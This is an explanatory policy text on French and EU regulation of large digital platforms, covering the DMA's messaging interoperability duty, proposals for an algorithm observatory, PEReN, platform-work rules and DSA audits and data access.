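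Parliament was working on similar ideas. A bill filed in the Senate in October 2019 covered users' free choice on their devices, dispute settlement and interoperability, according to the Senate's report on it. These match three of the government's four symmetric measures. The senators did not necessarily take them from the consultation, because Arcep had published its own proposals on devices in 2018 and had also sat in the government's working group. The National Assembly's report on digital platforms noted that the law did not define structuring platforms and imposed duties on large ones piecemeal.

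On 15 October 2020, Cédric O and the Dutch state secretary Mona Keijzer published a joint paper. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Regulate too powerful large digital platforms with access and behavioural measures* (2020), they wanted an EU authority that could impose access obligations, other duties and prohibitions case by case. These would apply to platforms that businesses must use to reach customers, or that consumers must use to find certain products. Agence Europe's *Digital Services Act* reports that the paper also supported a general list of "do's and don'ts". The paper's official page, the Government of the Netherlands' *Considerations of France, Belgium and the Netherlands regarding intervention on platforms* (2020), also names Belgium in its title.

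The joint French-Dutch paper came too late to put gatekeepers on the European agenda. The European Commission was already considering special rules for large platforms, including interoperability, in an internal note of April 2019, and it published an option for ex ante regulation of gatekeepers on 2 June 2020. According to the Commission's timetable, its departments were discussing a draft impact assessment on 6 October, nine days before the joint paper. Telecompaper's *France, Netherlands want EU regulator to tackle large digital platforms* traces the idea of early intervention to proposals that Keijzer made in 2019. The two governments may have influenced the details, but this sequence doesn't show that the French consultation did.

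### The DMA and its messaging duty

| | Government's options, January 2019 | CNNum's study, July 2020 | Franco-Dutch paper, October 2020 | DMA, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms covered | Systemic platforms, with criteria left open | Systemic social networks | Platforms that businesses or consumers cannot avoid | Gatekeepers, mainly identified by size |
| Duties | To be chosen from a list | A minimal duty, if any | General list plus case-by-case remedies | Fixed lists, with some room to specify details |
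| Interoperability | Of services in general | Messaging or reading posts | Access obligations | Messaging services and some device functions |
| Enforcement | Left open | National regulators within a European framework | An EU authority | European Commission |

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and if one of its main services has at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. The Commission can also designate companies that fall below these thresholds. A gatekeeper may not rank its own products above those of rivals or combine personal data from different services without users' consent. It must also let users transfer their data continuously and in real time, which goes beyond the portability that CNNum wanted to examine.

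The DMA does less about start-up purchases than many contributors had wanted. Gatekeepers must tell the Commission about planned purchases of digital companies of any size, but the Commission gains no new power to block them. In 2020 the French competition authority had suggested that national authorities refer small deals to the Commission under existing merger law. The EU Court of Justice ruled in September 2024 that they cannot refer deals they have no power to review themselves.

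The messaging duty resembles CNNum's second option. A smaller messaging service can ask a gatekeeper to connect with it, and the gatekeeper must do so free of charge and without weakening security, including end-to-end encryption. The duty first covered messages and files sent between two people. It extended to group chats two years after a service's designation and will extend to calls after four. It applies to Meta's WhatsApp and Messenger. In November 2025 Meta announced that WhatsApp would connect with two small services in Europe, BirdyChat and Haiket, for users who switched the function on. Signal and Threema, two services known for their privacy, had declined to connect. Their refusal supports CNNum's doubt that smaller competitors would want interoperability, but it is not evidence of how many users would want it.

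This duty would help Claire only if B had a messaging service, asked Meta for a connection and met Meta's technical conditions, and if she and her friends on WhatsApp all accepted such messages. Even then, she could not use B to read their posts on a social network. The DMA required the Commission to examine, in a review due by 3 May 2026, whether to extend the duty to social networks. Extending it to posts would come close to CNNum's third option and raise the same question of how to protect posts that users meant only for their friends.

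## Who should inspect platforms' algorithms

The DMA forbids gatekeepers from ranking their own products above their rivals', but a regulator can only enforce this if it can see how the ranking works. In autumn 2018, most regulators had no way to see this. Jean-Yves Ollier, a member of the Conseil d'État, led the working group that studied regulators' tools. According to the Secrétariat d'État chargé du numérique, regulators knew much less about platforms' practices than the platforms did, and there was too little research to close the gap. Regulators wanted software to examine the data, programs and devices that companies used, and people who could spot new practices early. Even applying existing law, such as the GDPR, now took technical skills that many of them lacked.

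This was the third urgent theme of the États généraux, and it attracted the fewest answers of the three. CNNum counted just over 70 contributions from about 50 contributors, and about 160 votes.

### What platforms already had to disclose

France already had a legal principle, loyauté, under which platforms must deal fairly and openly with users. CNNum had recommended it in its 2015 report *Ambition numérique* and wanted it to cover the algorithms that personalise, rank and list content. Parliament wrote a version of it into the Digital Republic law of 7 October 2016. The law defines a platform broadly, as any business that uses algorithms to rank other people's content, goods or services, or that brings people together online to sell, provide or share something. These businesses must explain how they rank offers and disclose any payment or ownership link that affects the order. Those with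 more than five million visitors a month must also publish good practices, which the consumer directorate, the DGCCRF, can check. A December 2018 law against false information added a duty to publish statistics on how far algorithms, rather than direct visits, lead people to content about public affairs.

These duties mostly concern what a platform says about its algorithm. Suppose a hotel site lists price, reviews and commission as its ranking criteria. Even if the list is accurate, a traveller cannot tell whether commission makes up 5% or 50% of a hotel's score. Someone has to test the site or look at its data to find out.

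Some contributors wanted the law to define loyauté for each sector and type of user. One, writing about the book trade, pointed out that online bookshops with their own self-publishing services compete with the publishers whose books they rank.

### An observatory in four versions

The government proposed an observatory that would use loyauté and transparency to tell consumers and businesses more about platforms' behaviour. The European Commission had announced one in April 2018, a group of unpaid experts who would advise it, mainly on how platforms treated the businesses that used them. The French working group considered four ways to build on it:

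- a French branch that would supply the EU observatory with information;
- a French observatory that would also evaluate platforms;
- a wider remit for the EU observatory, beyond relations with businesses;
- an EU agency for digital trust, which would also study discrimination and algorithms in general.

Officials also suggested that regulators pool their resources. They mentioned a proposal by the British think tank Doteveryone for an Office for Responsible Technology, which would audit algorithms and lend its expertise to other regulators.

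Many contributors doubted that France needed a new body. The EU observatory was not yet fully working, and CNNum reported that several contributors thought it premature to strengthen or copy it. Others preferred to act at European level in principle but thought France could move faster alone. CNNum's 2020 synthesis reads as more favourable. It describes contributors as "generally" in favour of an observatory with broad tasks, although it too records outright opposition. Contributors were fairly supportive of the EU agency, provided that "digital trust" was defined first.

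Supporters disagreed about what an observatory should do. Some wanted it to publish studies and collect reports from users and businesses. Others wanted it to mediate disputes, including those of platform workers, and a third group wanted it to investigate, examine algorithms and impose penalties. Several companies at the February 2019 workshops feared a "gendarme" and told CNNum that creating one would send the wrong signal to firms willing to cooperate. One suggestion was to sign agreements with platforms that volunteered. This could produce useful studies, but platforms with something to hide would be the least likely to volunteer.

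Contributors also disagreed about whether the observatory should deal only with platforms, to avoid taking on too much, or audit algorithms more widely. Many wanted it to include industry experts, but even some businesses worried about giving platforms a seat. A company might see sensitive information about a competitor, or learn who had complained about it and retaliate. The observatory could have avoided much of this problem by consulting companies without making them members.

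Some participants preferred to merge existing regulators, including the telecoms regulator Arcep, the data protection authority CNIL and the DGCCRF, into a single body with greater powers. This would have been difficult because the DGCCRF works under a minister, while EU law requires the CNIL to be fully independent. Another contributor proposed a team of technical, legal and investigative experts that regulators would share instead of each acting alone with limited means. Together, the regulators would have more influence over the largest platforms.

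### Checking algorithms before they change

The government raised a stronger option for systemic platforms, in which a regulator would check some changes to their algorithms in advance, at least those with a large potential effect. CNNum's synthesis reports little direct support for this. One contributor proposed agencies that would audit and rate algorithms affecting health, freedoms, public safety or work, with trade unions on their boards. Another doubted that platforms should have to disclose an algorithm before using it, and asked only for a clear explanation of the factors the algorithm took into account.

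Checking changes to algorithms before their release would have been difficult. Google alone made more than 3,000 changes to its search engine in 2018. A regulator would have had to choose which changes to examine before seeing their effects, and a long review could have delayed improvements and security fixes. The rating agencies would have avoided this delay, but they could have found a harmful change only after it had affected people.

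### Why a courier gets fewer jobs

Suppose Karim, a self-employed courier in Lyon, refuses a third of the deliveries his app offers because they pay too little for the distance. Over the next month, his offers fall from four an hour to three. The app may be penalising him for his refusals, but more couriers may also have signed up, or customers may be ordering less. The reason matters legally because a French transport law of December 2019 lets couriers refuse jobs without penalty. The law also entitles Karim to know the distance and minimum price before he accepts a job, but not how the app chose him.

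An observatory without access to the platform's data could have collected records from several hundred couriers and compared those who worked in the same district at the same hours. If couriers who often refused offers received fewer of them, that would suggest a penalty but not prove one, since those couriers might be slower or have lower ratings. To settle the question, an inspector would need either the platform's records or the ability to run its system twice, changing only the refusal rate.

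| Version of the observatory | What it could have found out | What it could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| French branch of the EU observatory | Patterns in couriers' complaints and records | Nothing directly; it would inform Brussels |
| French observatory that evaluates platforms | Differences between apps, and the penalty itself if it had access to the data | The platform's reputation, or its conduct if the law allowed sanctions |
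| EU observatory with a wider remit | Whether an app treats couriers differently from one country to another | EU policy, through advice to the Commission |
| EU agency for digital trust | Discrimination in the same app across Europe, if it had access | Uncertain, because the government did not define its powers |

In December 2020 a court in Bologna found that a system Deliveroo had used to allocate shifts in Italy was discriminatory. The system lowered the score of riders who missed a booked shift, whatever the reason, so riders who missed one because they were on strike lost priority.

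Participants in the French workshops noted that algorithms were platform workers' main tool, yet workers did not know what was in them. Some contributors wanted platforms to tell customers more about working conditions. They also suggested letting workers take proof of their experience to another platform.

CNNum published its own report, *Travail à l'ère des plateformes*, in July 2020, after about sixty hearings and a workshop with some fifteen platform workers. It recommended that platforms display a "Digiscore" from A to E to inform customers and workers about the platforms' behaviour. It also proposed a social observatory to give platforms and workers better information for negotiations, and said that work tools should be designed fairly and responsibly. It wanted platform workers to have the same conditions as employees on pay, working time and safety.

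A Digiscore might help Karim choose an app, but a platform with a good overall grade could still penalise refusals. The social observatory would have been more useful to him if it could have obtained data from platforms. France came close to this idea in 2021, when it created an authority called Arpe. Arpe organises negotiations between platforms and self-employed drivers and couriers, and collects data on these workers' activity.

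The EU directive on platform work, adopted in October 2024, gives Karim rights against the platform itself. The platform must tell him which automated systems monitor him or make decisions about his work, the main criteria they use and how much each one counts. He can ask for an explanation if it suspends his account or refuses to pay him, and only a human may decide to suspend or close the account. He can also take his ratings to another platform, much as contributors suggested in 2019. The platform must review the effects of its systems at least every two years. These rules protect self-employed couriers as well as employees, and data protection authorities such as the CNIL supervise most of them.

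France had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Without such a law, Karim could not sue the platform on the basis of the directive alone, because a directive does not directly bind a private company. However, French courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible.

### PEReN, a shared team of experts

On 31 August 2020 the government created the Pôle d'expertise de la régulation numérique (PEReN) by decree. It is a centre of data scientists that government departments and independent regulators can call on. The Ministère de la Culture describes PEReN's task as analysing how platforms work so that the authorities can adapt their rules or introduce new ones. PEReN reports jointly to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, and is attached to the Direction générale des entreprises (DGE), the economics ministry's business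 directorate.

Official explanations of PEReN resemble the diagnosis from the consultation's first phase. A text published by the Assemblée nationale justifies PEReN by citing the opacity of platforms' systems and regulators' dependence on the companies' goodwill. But it calls this a shared view, so the resemblance does not show that PEReN came from the consultation. The DGE is a more likely link between the two. Its officials had sat in Ollier's working group, and it already planned its own observatory of platforms as part of its work on informing the public and auditing companies such as Amazon and Facebook. CNNum connected that plan with its 2015 proposal for a European agency to rate platforms' loyauté, backed by algorithm experts on call.

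PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021* divides the office's work into shared technical tools, studies of platforms and help with drafting rules, and notes that some projects are too confidential to describe. In 2022 PEReN worked with the CNIL on a prototype that lets people prove their age online without revealing who they are. It later extended its mission to AI systems, and in 2025 the government made it one of the four members of INESIA, the French institute for evaluating AI.

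PEReN's means of observing platforms have also grown. An August 2025 decree in the Journal officiel (2025) specifies how it may automatically collect publicly accessible data from platforms. According to the version the French government sent to the European Commission, the decree is based on an October 2021 law, amended in May 2024. Insee's *Situation au répertoire Sirene* (2026) lists PEReN as still active in January 2026.

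Of the contributors' proposals, PEReN most resembles the shared team of experts. It can design tests for a regulator, but it cannot penalise a platform and does not publish ratings, as an evaluating observatory might have. Independent regulators also have to rely on a unit that answers to ministers, which could become awkward if a regulator and the government disagreed about a platform. In Karim's case, public data would not include the records of how the app allocates deliveries, and PEReN could help to analyse those records only if another authority obtained them.

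France did not create a single digital regulator, as Renaissance Numérique's *Numérique : l'urgence d'une interrégulation efficace* (2025) notes. In January 2022 it merged the broadcasting regulator CSA and the anti-piracy agency Hadopi into Arcom, as Ollier had recommended. Arcep, the CNIL and the DGCCRF remain separate, and a May 2024 law created a network to coordinate the authorities that deal with digital services.

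### Audits and data access under the DSA

The DSA gives regulators much of the access that supporters of a strong observatory wanted. All but the smallest online platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. The largest must also offer a version of these systems that does not rely on profiling users. The Commission can ask these platforms to explain their algorithms, inspect their premises and order them to open their databases. In 2023 it set up the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville, whose experts support this work. The centre is the nearest equivalent to the proposed EU agency, although it belongs to the Commission and has no enforcement powers.

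The largest platforms must pay for annual audits, which resemble the contributor's idea of rating agencies, but the auditors check compliance with the DSA and do not award a grade. Each platform chooses its own auditor, which gives audit firms a reason to be lenient in order to keep clients. The DSA limits this risk by restricting the other business an auditor can do with the platform and by requiring platforms to publish the audit reports.

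Researchers can provide a further check. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. These platforms must also let qualifying researchers use publicly accessible data. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such research. These rules would help Karim little, since they apply only to the largest platforms and were not designed for disputes about how an app allocates work.

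The DSA contains a weaker form of prior control. The largest platforms must assess the risks of any new feature likely to have a critical impact before they launch it, but they do not need a regulator's approval. In April 2024 the Commission opened a case against TikTok for launching TikTok Lite in France and Spain without such an assessment. The app rewarded users for watching videos, and the Commission feared that it could be addictive, especially for children. TikTok suspended the rewards within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU.
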